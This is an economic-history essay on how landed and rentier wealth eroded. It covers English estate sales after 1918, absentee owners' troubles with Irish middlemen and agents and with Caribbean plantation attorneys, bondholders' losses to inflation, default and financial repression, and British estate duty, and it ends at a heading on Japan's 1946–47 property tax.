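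Buying a quarter of England in four years at £27 an acre would have cost about £54 million a year. *England's Land* (Taranaki Daily News, 1921), citing *The Times*, reports that old estates worth £33.5 million were sold in 1920.

Such totals could miss private sales. On the Duke of Rutland's Belvoir estate, about 30% of the property on offer went to occupiers before the public auction, according to Goadby Marwood History, a local history site. If the total for 1920 left out a similar share everywhere, the true figure would be about £48 million. Resales have the opposite effect, because anyone adding up sales would count the same acres several times. An MP complained in Hansard (1918) that one speculator had bought the Redesdale estate in Northumberland and sold it to another, who was already advertising it again.

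One farm's price is a weak basis for a national estimate, but these calculations suggest that well under a quarter of England's land changed hands in those four years. The transfer was still probably very large, and much of the land seems to have gone from landlords to the farmers already on it.

Selling was often a good decision. The tenant of the Wakefield farm, who had been paying £247 a year, bought it for £6,250, or about 25 years' rent. Invested in government War Loan at 5%, that sum would yield the seller £312 a year, with no repairs to pay for. Average farm rents fell by another 26% between 1921 and 1936, and the new owners bore that loss. A sale from this period is therefore poor evidence that the family was ruined.

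### Decline or survival

Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) describes the landed elite as "a failing and fragmenting class" from the late 1870s to the late 1930s. He accepts that many landowners diversified and that a few great families stayed extraordinarily rich, but he gives more weight to the estates that broke up and the families that disappeared.

Other historians stress how many estates survived. Thompson thought claims about the disappearance of country estates were greatly exaggerated. All 26 ducal estates shrank between 1877 and 1966, but only four vanished. Beckett reports that in 1980 half of large landowners still owned all or much of the core estate their family had held a century earlier. These facts are compatible with Cannadine's account, since a family can keep its house and core estate after selling most of its land.

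Bond and Morton place the decline later than Cannadine does. They found valuations for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018. Recorded wealth held up through the agricultural depression but fell among peers who inherited their titles after about 1922. They found no link with farmland prices. Their earlier article, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), dates serious decline from the Second World War and finds that rich businessmen with new titles had masked a decline in the interwar years.

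Bond and Morton find no link between peers' personal wealth and farmland prices, but this is less surprising than it looks because they exclude settled property, where most families kept their land. They argue that income from settled land would still end up in the heir's personal wealth. That would happen only if he saved some of it, and he could also respond to lower rents by spending less rather than saving less. Their evidence is good on the personal fortunes of peers, but it can't rule out large losses on family estates before 1914.

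Death duties and other changes that affected all large fortunes probably explain more of the decline in peers' wealth after 1918 than their ownership of land does. The richest 1% owned about 70% of British wealth around 1900 and under 20% in the early 1980s, and peers' personal wealth fell roughly in line with that of the rich in general. Business peers, who had been richer than the older landed families, also lost their lead.

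### Share and living standard

A landowner's share of national income could fall much faster than his living standard. Suppose rents fall by 29% while consumer prices fall by 15% and the nation's total money income rises by half. A landowner whose whole income falls in line with rents loses about 16% of his purchasing power, but his share of national income falls by 53%, mostly because the nation's total income has grown.

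Peers eventually lost purchasing power too. In an article for The Conversation about their research, Bond and Morton estimate that peers' mean wealth fell from over £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century to about £5 million later. The median peer with a valuation still died a millionaire, in 2018 prices, in every decade. Some peers without a valuation may have been poor, while others had put their money into trusts. Since the 1980s, peers' average recorded wealth has returned to Victorian levels when adjusted for inflation, but not relative to the size of the economy.

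Many former landed families stayed rich but could not live as their grandparents had, because a country house needed a large staff and wages had risen with the rest of the economy.

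## Absentee owners and the agents who ran their property

Most great English landowners spent part of the year on their estates and could see how a steward ran them. Many owners of Irish land lived in England, and many owners of Caribbean sugar plantations lived across the Atlantic. These absentees relied on agents to run their property and knew little about it beyond what the agents wrote in their letters.

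An agent knows more than the owner about the property and about his own effort, and he may gain from things that cost the owner money. Economists call this the agency problem. The owner can check on the agent, but that is expensive, especially from a distance. Trustees and fund managers raise the same problem, as would AI systems that managed people's assets.

In 1754 Nathaniel Nisbitt, who managed land in Ulster for Lord Abercorn, reported in a letter quoted by the Ulster Historical Foundation that he had advised more tenants to enclose their farms, but they "cou'd not or wou'd not agree among themselves". Abercorn could not easily tell from the letter whether the tenants were stubborn or Nisbitt had barely tried. William Vassall, who owned the Green River plantation in Jamaica and lived in London, wrote to ask his manager why the enslaved people there suffered so much more from sores than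 those on other estates. As The Loyalist Collection describes the exchange, the manager might have caused the problem himself by the way he ran the plantation.

### How an agent's share adds up

Even an honest and capable agent charges a fee, and a dishonest one can also bill the owner £120 for repairs that cost £100. He can let a farm cheaply to a cousin, or to a tenant who bribes him, and the owner will see a steady rent without learning that someone else would have paid more. Neglect is even harder to detect. If an agent stops draining the fields, he can send the owner more money for several years while the land gets worse.

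If an agent takes an extra 1% of a fortune every year, after 50 years the owner has e^(−0.01 × 50), or about 61%, of the wealth he would otherwise have had. A rentier feels the loss much sooner, because he lives off the fortune. The family in the earlier example could spend only 1% of its wealth a year and keep its share of the economy, and the agent's extra 1% would take all of that.

If land is worth 20 years' rent, an agent who takes 5% of the rent costs the owner only 0.25% of the land's value each year, which leaves 88% of the value after 50 years. How well the agent lets and maintains the land matters much more than his fee.

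### Irish middlemen

Irish landlords often dealt with middlemen as well as agents. An agent collected rents and sent them to the landlord. A middleman was a tenant who rented a large area on a long lease, sublet it as small farms, and kept the difference between the rent he collected and the rent he paid.

A typical eighteenth-century lease combined the lifetimes of three named people with a fixed number of years. Such leases lasted half a century or more on average, according to the encyclopedia article *Subdivision and Subletting of Holdings*, during which the landlord could not raise the rent or easily prevent subletting. If a middleman rents land for £500 a year, its full rental value at first, and the undertenants' rents then rise by 1% a year, they pay £908 after 60 years and the middleman keeps 45% of it. If the land would be worth 20 years' rent without the lease, he is then taking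 more than 2% of that value each year.

The English agricultural writer Arthur Young recorded how landlords defended letting their land to middlemen in his *Tour in Ireland* (1780, Sections 5-6). They said that small tenants were too poor to pay reliably, so it was better to accept a lower rent from one wealthier man who would collect the rents and be liable for the total. A middleman who didn't want to collect rents himself could let the land to another middleman, and each took a profit from what the farmer at the bottom paid.

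Young thought the landlords got very little for their money. Many middlemen lived in Dublin, Bath or London, and even those who lived on the land rarely improved it. He saw farms at the end of 50- to 70-year leases where the middleman's own residence looked no better than the poor fields around it. Several large landlords told him that small farmers were their best payers and middlemen their worst. Many had dropped middlemen and found that their rents came in more reliably.

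Young was campaigning against middlemen and had spent a year managing an estate in County Cork, so he was not neutral. But the landlords had no obvious reason to mislead him about who paid them. Some landlords also had a political motive for letting tenants subdivide the land, because until 1829 small tenants with a qualifying lease could vote. After 1815 landlords gradually granted fewer leases and began to combine small farms into larger ones.

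### Irish agents

Agents had a terrible reputation too. Edward Wakefield, who published a survey of Ireland in the 1810s, accused them of open bribery and corruption, and later novelists made the villainous agent a stock character. Reilly (2010), in *Land Agents and Estate Management in King’s County during the Great Famine*, identified ninety agents who worked in the county between 1838 and 1853, and argues that fiction and nationalist politics shaped how people remembered them. Frederick Ponsonby, who inspected an estate there in 1847, praised its agent's integrity and said the tenants loved him, but added that this was rare in Ireland.

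The job was also dangerous. Reilly found that attackers killed at least nine agents in the county over those fifteen years, and shot or otherwise injured twenty more. Part of an agent's pay was therefore compensation for work that the owner did not want to do himself. Hiring an agent did not always protect the owner. Reilly suggests that Lord Norbury may have been murdered in 1839 because of how his agent, George Garvey, managed the estate.

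### Were absentee estates worse run?

In *Sections 13-16* of the same book, Young estimated that absentees drew £732,700 a year in rent from Ireland. He thought that a distant landlord heard no complaints, and that an agent could satisfy him just by sending the money on time. But he also named absentees who had spent heavily on their estates. For example, the Earl of Shelburne had tried to introduce English farming methods, and the Duke of Devonshire had built a bridge at Lismore.

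Around 1850, two writers in Dublin disagreed about absenteeism. Ebenezer Shackleton, in *Thoughts on reading the Hon. John P. Vereker's paper on absenteeism*, claimed that absentees' tenants were doing better than those of some resident landlords. A. J. Maley, in *Observations upon the economic effects of absenteeism on Ireland*, thought that absenteeism injured the country. They could both have been right. If a landlord spent his rents in London, Irish shopkeepers and craftsmen lost business, but the landlord was no poorer.

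A fair comparison would need a clear definition of an absentee, and absentee and resident estates with similar land and tenants. According to History Home, between a third and a half of Irish landowners before 1845 were absentees, but many of them lived elsewhere in Ireland, and anyone with several estates was absent from all but one. The Irish evidence shows that some owners lost a great deal to middlemen, but it is too weak to show that absentees generally did worse than resident owners.

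### Famine arrears and forced sales

When the potato crop failed from 1845, many small tenants could not pay their rent. Middlemen who collected no rent could not pay their own, so arrears built up at every level. Landlords also had to pay higher local taxes for poor relief, while their mortgage interest stayed the same.

Many Irish estates were insolvent before the famine. By 1844 the Court of Chancery already had 874 Irish estates under receivers, managers appointed by the court (Crowley 2017, *‘The Five Year Experiment’*). Creditors could rarely force a sale, because the legal costs were often far greater than the debt. The owner kept the title and a very small income, and had no money to invest.

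Critics at the time complained that estates lost value and took on more debt under the receivers. An owner could not simply dismiss a manager the court had chosen. Many Osage owners in Oklahoma later had the same problem with court-appointed guardians.

The Encumbered Estates Act of 1849 set up a court that could sell an estate at the request of the owner or a creditor. The court divided the proceeds among the creditors and gave the buyer a clear title. By 1857, according to Historical Ballinrobe's *The Encumbered Estates Acts, 1848 and 1849*, the court had sold about 3,000 estates covering 5 million acres, which is roughly a quarter of Ireland.

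The government had hoped to attract English investors. The nationalist writer John Mitchel, in the chapter reproduced in Library Ireland's *Incumbered Estates Act*, reports 7,216 buyers by May 1857, 6,902 of them Irish. Mitchel fiercely opposed British rule, but he took at least some of his sales figures from official returns.

A forced sale in a bad market could wipe out an owner whose land would normally have sold for more than he owed. Suppose an estate earns £5,000 a year in rent and has debts of £60,000. If it sells for 20 years' rent, or £100,000, the owner keeps £40,000 after paying the debts. If it sells for 12 years' rent, or £60,000, he keeps nothing.

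These sales are weak evidence against absentee ownership, because the court sold the estates of indebted owners wherever they lived. A bad agent could make an owner's debts worse, but so could the owner's spending or a mortgage to pay for daughters' portions.

### Caribbean planters and their attorneys

A sugar planter who moved to Britain gave someone on the island a power of attorney. The attorney did not need to be a lawyer and was often another planter. He ordered supplies, shipped the sugar and supervised the overseers, who lived on the plantations and forced the enslaved people to work. Attorneys usually earned a commission on the sugar they shipped, and some also received an annual fee. Others worked for favours, such as having the owner look after their children at school in England.

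Attorneys paid by commission had a reason to ship more sugar even when doing so lost the owner money. Suppose an attorney on a 5% commission spends £1,000 of the owner's money to produce another £800 worth of sugar. The owner loses £200 before paying the commission, but the attorney earns £40. Enslaved people suffered by far the worst harm. The attorney also gained from driving them harder, since he was paid on the current crop and might have left before their illness and early deaths reduced later ones.

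Historians such as Lowell Ragatz and Eric Williams blamed absenteeism for neglected and badly managed plantations, and Williams called it the curse of the Caribbean. Barry Higman, in *Plantation Jamaica* (2005), challenged this account with detailed studies of two attorneys, Simon Taylor at Golden Grove and Isaac Jackson at Montpelier. He argued that attorneys were often capable managers who wanted to protect their professional reputations, but he did not defend how they treated people. He judged that their management "squeezed the maximum possible product from the system and the people it oppressed".

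Higman also found that Jamaican estates under attorneys in 1832 were less likely than other estates to have stopped production by 1847, after Parliament had abolished slavery and compensated the owners. He recognised that this did not prove the attorneys were better managers, because they tended to run larger estates on better land. Once an estate had about 1,000 acres or 250 enslaved workers, its owner could often afford to retire to Britain. Successful estates were therefore more likely to have absentee owners, so a simple comparison overstates how much their attorneys contributed.

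Smith and Forster (2018), in *'The Curse of the Caribbean'?*, compared agent-run and owner-run sugar estates using records from 108 estates on St Vincent and the Grenadines between 1814 and 1829. Agent-run estates produced an average of 193 hogsheads of sugar a year (a hogshead was a barrel holding about 1,500 pounds), compared with 144 on owner-run estates. But 46 of the estates switched between owners and agents at least once, so Smith and Forster could also compare the same estate under both. In that comparison, an estate produced about 4 hogsheads fewer under an agent, a difference small enough to be chance.

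An owner may still have switched to an agent because he expected better or worse harvests. Smith and Forster therefore looked separately at eight estates that an agent had to run because the owner had died without a successor to take over. Output dipped on some of them around the time of the death but showed no general decline afterwards. Eight estates are too few to settle the question, though they fit the main result.

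The main result also has a wide margin of error, from about 15 hogsheads fewer under an agent to 8 more, so it is consistent with a true loss of 8% of the average crop. If costs took three-quarters of revenue and did not change, that loss would cut the owner's profit by about a third. More importantly, Smith and Forster had no data on costs or profits, so they could not tell whether an attorney who produced as much sugar as the owner would have was overcharging him for supplies.

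### When absentee ownership worked

Sugar was relatively easy to monitor from a distance. An owner in London could count the hogsheads that arrived and look up the market price, so an attorney could not easily hide a large part of the crop. Owners also demanded more detailed accounts over time, including lists of the enslaved people and records of their daily work. They had more trouble judging whether the expenses were honest or the soil was wearing out. Similarly, an Irish landlord could check that his tenants had paid what they owed but not whether a new tenant would have paid more.

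Owners also did better when they could replace a bad agent. By the end of the eighteenth century, Caribbean planters were offering higher salaries and bonuses to keep experienced managers. Smith and Forster describe three-year contracts on the Lascelles family's estates in Barbados, with bonuses that rose with performance. Agents there also had to sign a bond promising to pay a sum of money if they broke their obligations. Irish agents were more independent than English ones, and sons often succeeded their fathers, which probably made agents there harder to replace.

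A bond or a lease is useful only if the owner can enforce it at a reasonable cost. Irish creditors before 1849 had valid claims that were too expensive to pursue. Parliament later extended the Encumbered Estates system to the West Indies, where many plantations were also deep in debt.

Some absentees checked how their estates were run. Hugh Perry Keane complained of "villainous mismanagement" on his St Vincent estate and crossed the Atlantic twice to deal with it, work that made him less of a rentier. James Adam Gordon sent a special attorney to inspect his plantation there in 1824 and received a very critical report. Large owners could afford this more easily, since a £500 inspection would take 1% of an income of £50,000 but half of an income of £1,000.

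## How inflation, default and low interest rates wore away bondholders' wealth

A government bond spares its owner most of the trouble that absentee landlords had with agents. The owner has no tenants to choose or drains to maintain, and can easily check whether the interest has arrived. But an ordinary bond promises fixed sums of money, and the state that owes them usually controls the currency. If prices rise enough, the state can make every payment on time and still return much less purchasing power than it borrowed.

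Subtracting inflation from the interest rate gives only an approximate real return. The exact formula is (1 + *i*) / (1 + *π*) − 1, where *i* is the interest rate and *π* is the inflation rate. If a bond pays 3% while prices rise by 8% a year, the real return is −4.6%.

Suppose a woman puts £1,000 into this bond for ten years. If she reinvests all the interest at 3%, she ends with £1,344, which buys what £622 did at the start. If she lives on the interest, as a rentier does, her last £30 of interest buys what £14 did at the start, and the £1,000 she gets back buys what £463 did.

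Nobody who expected 8% inflation would willingly lend at 3% if they had somewhere better to put the money. Some bondholders lost because inflation rose after they lent, and others because the borrower defaulted or changed the terms. After 1945 many lost because governments had closed off better investments.

### German savers, 1914–1925

German officials had planned since 1891 for a short, victorious war, after which the mark would return to gold, according to 1914-1918-online's *War Finance and Monetary Consequences*. So savers who bought the government's 5% war bonds could reasonably expect to be repaid in sound money.

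By 1918 the German state owed 156 billion marks. In November 1923 a US dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks, so the entire debt was worth less than four US cents. Time's *GERMANY* reported that early in 1924 the government stopped paying interest and principal on its internal debt, at least until it had paid all its war reparations. The suspension made little difference to bondholders, because inflation had already destroyed the value of their bonds.

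Interest and dividends had made up 15% of German national income before the war, according to Financial History (2022). Bank depositors and people who had lent on mortgages lost along with the bondholders, while farmers, homeowners and companies with old debts gained. Shares gave only partial protection. Financial History cites Frau Eisenmenger of Vienna, whose industrial shares rose during Austria's own inflation but by less than the cost of living, as she later realised.

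German creditors recovered a little through the courts and parliament. In November 1923 the supreme court ruled that a borrower could not pay off a prewar mortgage with worthless paper. Under new laws in July 1925, mortgage lenders generally recovered 25% of the original gold value. Holders of government bonds got much less, and the amount depended on when they had bought.

Germany gave bondholders 25 Reichsmarks (the new currency) of new debt for each 1,000 marks of old bonds. Anyone who had bought since July 1920 got only this new debt, and could not demand interest or repayment until Germany had settled its reparations. Anyone who had held the bonds continuously since before that date also entered a lottery. When a holder's number was drawn, the government paid five times the new debt's face value, or 125 Reichsmarks, plus 4.5% interest for each year since the start of 1926. The law, reprinted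 in *III. Anleiheablösung* (1929), spread the repayments over 30 years.

At a discount rate of 8%, close to market rates in the later 1920s, that payment was worth about 121 marks if the bond was drawn after one year, 66 after fifteen years and 29 after thirty. The average is about 70 marks, or 7% of the original sum. The delay was especially hard on people who had lived on their interest, because the bond paid them nothing until it was drawn. The law offered a small annuity to those in need.

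### French government bonds

French savers lost more slowly, and the state kept paying them. A Parisian family in 1912 might have received 3,000 francs a year from 3% *rentes*, about three times the average income from work. By 1927 prices had risen almost sixfold, so the same 3,000 francs bought what a little over 500 had bought before. In 1928 the government fixed the franc at about a fifth of its prewar gold value, which ended any hope of recovering the loss.

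Holders of the newer loans earned more interest until 1932. In July that year, the Wairarapa Daily Times' *WAR LOAN BONDS* (1932) reported that the French government was planning a scheme to cut interest, persuaded by the success of a British one. In September, the French government replaced several loans that paid 5% or more with bonds that paid 4.5%.

A second inflation, during and after the Second World War, destroyed most of the value the old *rentes* still had. By 1950 French prices were more than a hundred times their 1914 level, so the family's 3,000 francs bought less than 30 francs had bought before the First World War.

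### Foreign bonds and default

Printing money does not reduce what a government owes in gold or another country's currency, so a government that can't or won't pay such a debt has to default.

Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch (2022) found in *Sovereign Bonds Since Waterloo* that bonds governments issued in foreign currencies returned an average of more than 6% a year after inflation between 1815 and 2016, even counting defaults, major wars and global crises. That was 3 to 4 percentage points more than British or American government bonds returned. Their data covers up to 91 countries and includes 266,000 monthly prices from the London and New York markets.

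Governments that defaulted rarely repudiated their debts completely, as Russia did in 1918. Meyer and colleagues also examined more than 300 debt restructurings, in which governments replaced old bonds with less generous ones, and found that the median creditor loss was below 50%.

High interest rates more than made up for these losses. Suppose a portfolio of foreign bonds would earn 7% a year after inflation without defaults. If 2% of the portfolio defaults each year and investors lose 45% of the value of the defaulted bonds, the annual return falls by 0.9 percentage points, to about 6%.

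To earn that return, an investor had to own bonds from many countries and save part of the interest to cover defaults. In this example, a rentier who spends the full 7% loses 0.9% of the capital each year, or half of it in 77 years. Many people also held bonds from far fewer countries. French households that had put much of their savings into Russian bonds did not benefit from the average return across 91 countries.

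### Britain's War Loan

The 5% War Loan was the largest single part of Britain's national debt, with £2,086 million outstanding in 1932. The government could repay it at face value from 1929, and market interest rates had since fallen. On 30 June 1932 Neville Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, wrote to every holder, inviting them to exchange their bonds for new ones that paid 3.5% (letter reprinted in Hansard, 1959). They could instead ask for their money back in full.

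Holders who did nothing got the new bonds, and The Spectator (1932) expected apathy to add large amounts to the total converted. Holders who accepted by the end of July received a bonus of £1 per £100. The Treasury also asked the City to hold back new share and bond issues during the offer, so investors had fewer places to move their cash. Within weeks, 2,036,700 of the 2.6 million holders had applied to convert, according to Time's *Foreign News*.

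This was a 30% cut in income without a default. The Daily Telegraph, quoted in the New Zealand Herald's *TRIUMPH FOR TREASURY* (1932), acknowledged that some holders had hoped for 4% but thought they had all done very well out of the loan. That was a reasonable view of those who had bought around 1920. British prices fell by about 40% between 1920 and 1932, so £35 of interest in 1932 bought roughly a fifth more than £50 had in 1920.

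Holders who kept the new bonds did much worse over the following decades. The bonds had no final repayment date, so the government could keep paying 3.5% for as long as it chose. It repaid them in 2015, when £100 bought less than £2 had bought in 1932.

### Financial repression after 1945

The Second World War left several governments with debts larger than their yearly national income. They reduced these debts partly through financial repression, which combines low interest rates with rules that keep savers' money in government debt. *The Liquidation of Government Debt* (Reinhart and Sbrancia, 2014) describes caps on the interest banks could pay, controls on moving money abroad, and requirements that banks and pension funds hold government bonds. Americans also could not legally own gold bullion between 1933 and the end of 1974.

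In the United States, the Federal Reserve bought and sold government bonds to keep the yield on the longest ones at or below 2.5%. The cap ended in 1951, when the Treasury offered some holders 2.75% if they exchanged their bonds for 29-year ones they could not sell in the market. William McChesney Martin, the Treasury official in charge, admitted to the Federal Reserve that this was a trick, "an attempt to lock up as much as possible" of the long-term debt.

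Reinhart and Sbrancia measured creditors' losses by calculating the average interest rate on each government's debt every year, weighted by the amount outstanding on each bond or loan, and adjusting it for inflation. When this real rate was negative, they multiplied it by the stock of domestic debt. For example, if a government's domestic debt equals its GDP, the average interest rate is 2.5% and inflation is 6%, the real rate is −3.3% and creditors lose 3.3% of GDP to the state that year.

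The table gives their results for five of the twelve countries they studied, for 1945–1980.

| Country | Share of years with a negative real rate | Average real rate | Lowest real rate | Average transfer in negative years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 65% | −6.6% | −34.5% (1948) | 6.1 |
| United Kingdom | 67% | −1.7% | −11.2% (1975) | 3.3 |
| Argentina | 94% | −21.5% | −73.5% (1976) | 3.1 |
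| United States | 50% | −0.3% | −13.6% (1946) | 1.9 |
| Sweden | 56% | −0.4% | −7.9% (1952) | 0.6 |

Argentina treated its creditors far worse than Britain did but gained about the same share of GDP, because its domestic debt market shrank, leaving much less debt to erode.

The estimates are rough. The same paper's text gives slightly lower shares of negative years for Britain and the United States (58% and 47%). In their 2011 version, Reinhart and Sbrancia put the transfer at 3 to 4% of GDP in both countries and around 5% in Australia and Italy.

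The method also leaves out years when the real rate was positive but lower than a free market would have paid. Nobody knows what that market rate would have been, so Reinhart and Sbrancia tried several. If it was between 1% and 3% after inflation, the American government saved 1 to 2.1% of GDP a year. At 2.1% a year, the savings over 36 years add up to about three-quarters of one year's GDP.

Before tax, someone who reinvested all the interest for 36 years would have kept 54% of the original purchasing power at the British average of −1.7% a year, and only 9% at the French average. A British rentier who spent the interest would have lost much more, since British prices rose roughly ninefold over the period.

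Reinhart and Sbrancia estimate that inflation took lenders by surprise in only 15 to 28% of the years with negative real rates, though they warn that past expectations are hard to measure. If the estimate is roughly right, many savers could see the losses coming but had few legal ways to avoid them. One was to buy shares. Sbrancia (2012), in *A Study of Debt and Inflation During a Period of Financial Repression*, found that the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe debt, almost doubled in these years.

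### Keynes and the "euthanasia of the rentier"

When John Maynard Keynes looked forward to the "euthanasia of the rentier" in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he had in mind something different from the events of this period, which people often describe with his phrase.

Keynes thought owners could charge interest only because capital was scarce, much as landlords could charge rent because land was scarce. Land is naturally scarce, but a society can build more machines and houses. If the state kept interest rates low and encouraged enough investment, he expected capital to become so plentiful within a generation or two that its return would cover little more than wear and tear, risk, and the skill of choosing investments. People could still save for later, but nobody could live on the interest for ever. He expected this to happen gradually, without a revolution.

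Under financial repression, by contrast, capital can remain scarce and profitable while savers are stuck with government bonds. The wider gap between returns on shares and bonds after 1945 is more consistent with this than with Keynes's prediction. Keynes also understood how inflation could pay for a war, and in *How to Pay for the War* (1940) called it a "mighty tax gatherer". According to Reinhart and Sbrancia, he preferred a one-off tax on capital but doubted that a government would adopt it.

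### Did political representation protect creditors?

In 1672 Charles II of England stopped payments on much of his debt, and his lenders could do little about it. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 solved this problem. Parliament, which represented many of those wealthy enough to lend, took control of taxes and borrowing, so a king could no longer change the terms of a loan alone. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

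The political scientist David Stasavage argued in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003) that a parliament protected creditors only when they belonged to the coalition that controlled it. In Britain that coalition was the Whig party, and lenders worried when the Tories, who had more support among landowners paying the land tax, gained power. In *States of Credit* (2011) he made a similar argument about European city-states. Merchants there often sat on the councils that ran the debt they owned, and their cities could borrow earlier and more cheaply than kings.

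The timing is a problem for North and Weingast's argument, because Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688 and moved mainly with wars.

Twentieth-century bondholders could vote but still lost heavily. In Britain the 2.6 million War Loan holders were less than a tenth of the electorate, and the House of Commons cheered when Chamberlain announced the conversion, according to Time. German savers formed their own party in 1926 but won only two seats in the national parliament in 1928. Middle-class interests conflicted because inflation had wiped out the mortgage debts of many property owners, who had a separate party. *Inflation, Revaluation, and the Crisis of Middle-Class Politics* (2008) argues that Germany's party system was already well on the way to breaking up before the Depression.

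Bondholders still gained something from having votes. After years of campaigning by savers, the German laws of 1925 gave bondholders more than the complete suspension of 1924 had. But a small share of a mass electorate gives them much less power than a place in the governing coalition, so these losses fit Stasavage's argument better than North and Weingast's.

Bondholders also found it harder to defend themselves against inflation and interest-rate caps than against default. A legislature full of creditors can easily tell when a king misses a payment, but inflation and rate caps reduce bondholders' wealth even when every payment is made. Reinhart and Sbrancia point out that most voters find financial repression much harder to see than an ordinary tax.

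Britain treated bondholders very differently after its two largest war debts. In 1819 the national debt was about 260% of GDP, and it took over 40 years to fall to about 100%. After 1947 it fell by a similar amount in 20 years, although the economy grew at about the same rate in both periods. In the nineteenth century few people could vote, and the government taxed the beer and sugar of the poor to pay bondholders in gold-backed money. After 1945 every adult could vote, and many wanted the state to spend on housing and health care instead. But Britain had also left the gold standard, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to voting.

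Foreign bondholders had no vote in the countries that owed them money, yet on average they earned over 6% a year after inflation. They charged enough interest to cover the risk, and the borrower could not print the currency it owed. Investors who spread their money widely could therefore do well without political representation. Voters who kept all their savings in their own government's bonds could still lose nearly everything.

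### Long bonds since 2021

Interest rates fell again after the 2008 financial crisis. Reinhart and Sbrancia calculate that short-term government debt in advanced economies paid an average of −0.5% after inflation in 2008–2012. They also see signs of renewed financial repression. For example, Spain's social security reserve fund raised the share of its assets held in Spanish government bonds from 50% in 2007 to 97.5%.

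At the end of 2021, a 30-year US government bond paid about 1.9% a year. Inflation then rose sharply and central banks raised interest rates. By the end of 2024, similar bonds paid about 4.8%, and American consumer prices were 13% higher than three years earlier.

A 30-year bond bought for $1,000 in 2021 would have sold for about $570 roughly three years later, because buyers could get far more interest elsewhere. Even with the interest added, an investor who sold would have lost about 45% after inflation. An owner who kept the bond and lived on the interest could buy only 12% less with it, but still had to wait 27 years for the $1,000. If inflation averages 2.5% over those years, the repayment will buy what about $450 bought in 2021.

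These losses came from a rise in market interest rates, whereas financial repression holds rates down. Someone who bought a new bond at 4.8% would earn about 2.2% a year after inflation of 2.5%. The losses fell on people who already held bonds that paid very low rates for decades. The 100-year bond that Austria sold in 2020 pays 0.85% a year, and if investors require 3%, it is worth only about a third of its face value.

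Savers can now buy index-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. The Society of Professional Economists' *Beware of financial repression* notes that a government that owes a lot of this debt gains much less from inflation. But this protection can be expensive. In late 2021 investors paid so much for long index-linked British bonds that a buyer who held them to maturity would lose more than 2% a year relative to the official price index, or over 45% in 30 years.

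## Taxes on inherited and invested wealth

Shares and index-linked bonds can protect a fortune from inflation, but governments can tax the income from both and take part of the capital when the owner dies. Before 1914 these taxes were small in most of Europe. By the late 1940s they could take most of a large fortune within a generation.

### How each tax slows a fortune's growth

A tax on capital income takes a share of each year's return. At 40%, it reduces a return of 5% to 3%. A yearly wealth tax of 2% costs the same in that case, but the owner also owes it in years when the assets earn nothing.

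A tax at death usually comes once a generation. A 40% tax every 30 years is equivalent to losing −ln(0.6)/30, or about 1.7%, a year. At 80%, the loss is 5.4% a year, so a family that earns 5% after inflation would get poorer even if it spent nothing. Wealth falls faster when deaths come close together. If an heir dies five years after the parent, two 40% taxes take 64% of the fortune in that time.

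A one-off levy reduces a fortune once but does not change its later growth rate. If the fortune grows by 0.5% a year, a 50% levy removes about 139 years of growth.

### British estate duty

In 1894 a Liberal government introduced estate duty. The *Finance Act, 1894* applied it to "all property, real or personal, settled or not settled", so a strict settlement no longer kept land out of the main death tax. The Act's rates started at 1% on estates of £100 to £500 and rose to 8% on estates worth over £1 million, or £116 million in 2025 prices according to the IEA's *A Taxing Inheritance* (2026). The top rate, paid once every 30 years, costs an estate less than 0.3% of its value a year.

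By then Parliament had given most men the vote through the reforms of 1867 and 1884. The House of Lords could still reject any bill, though by convention it did not block budgets. In 1909 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed higher death duties, an extra tax on the largest incomes and new taxes on land, including 20% of any rise in its value. The Lords broke the convention by rejecting his budget, but passed it after the Liberals stayed in office at the election of January 1910. The Parliament Act of 1911 then ended the Lords' power to block money bills and let them delay most other bills for only about two years.

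Landowners still got rid of the land taxes, which the government refunded in 1920 (O'Donovan 2021, *One-off wealth taxes*). Estate duty kept rising. The rates below from 1910 come from *Estate duty framework* (2011), an encyclopedia article reposted on a blog.

| Year | Top rate | Equivalent yearly loss over 30 years | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 8% | 0.3% | Peace, Liberal government |
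| 1910 | 15% | 0.5% | Peace, Liberal government |
| 1914 | 20% | 0.7% | Just before the war |
| 1919 | 40% | 1.7% | Just after the war |
| 1930 | 50% | 2.3% | Peace, Labour government |
| 1940 | 65% | 3.5% | War |
| 1946 | 75% | 4.6% | Peace, Labour government |
| 1949 | 80% | 5.4% | Peace, Labour government |

Income tax rose too. O'Donovan reports that in 1948 the highest earners faced a standard rate of 45% and a surtax of up to 52.5%, so they kept only £2.50 of an extra £100 in dividends. That year the government also charged a one-off Special Contribution of up to 50% of investment income. The richest owners therefore owed more tax on their top slice of investment income than the slice itself was worth, and some had to sell assets to pay.

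### How estates avoided the duty

The simplest way to avoid estate duty was to give the property away early. In 1894 a gift escaped duty if the giver lived for another year. Parliament lengthened this period to three years in 1910, five in 1946 and seven in 1968. The giver also had to stop benefiting from the property, so a rentier who needed all his rents could not use this method. It suited people rich enough to give away half their fortune and live on the rest.

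Settlements also helped families limit the duty at first. Once a family had paid duty on settled land, with a small extra charge, it generally paid nothing when later life tenants under the same settlement died. Parliament ended this exemption in 1914. Some families turned to discretionary trusts, in which trustees choose which relatives receive the income. Because no relative owned a fixed share that could pass at death, these trusts largely escaped the duty until 1969.

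From 1949, duty on farmland was 45% below the standard rate, so the top rate on farmland was 44% instead of 80%. This gave rich people with no interest in farming a reason to buy farms in old age.

A family that paid 80% in one generation and avoided the duty in the next lost an average of 2.7% a year instead of 5.4%. Nobody knows how many families managed this, because the British data on gifts are incomplete, as Anthony Atkinson's *Wealth and inheritance in Britain from 1896 to the present* (2018) acknowledges.

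Early totals are also inconclusive. Lloyd George's figures in Hansard show that the capital on which estates paid duty fell from £289 million in 1899–1900 to about £272 million in 1908–09. Gifts could explain the fall, but government bonds also lost about a fifth of their price over that decade.

### Japan's property tax of 1946–47

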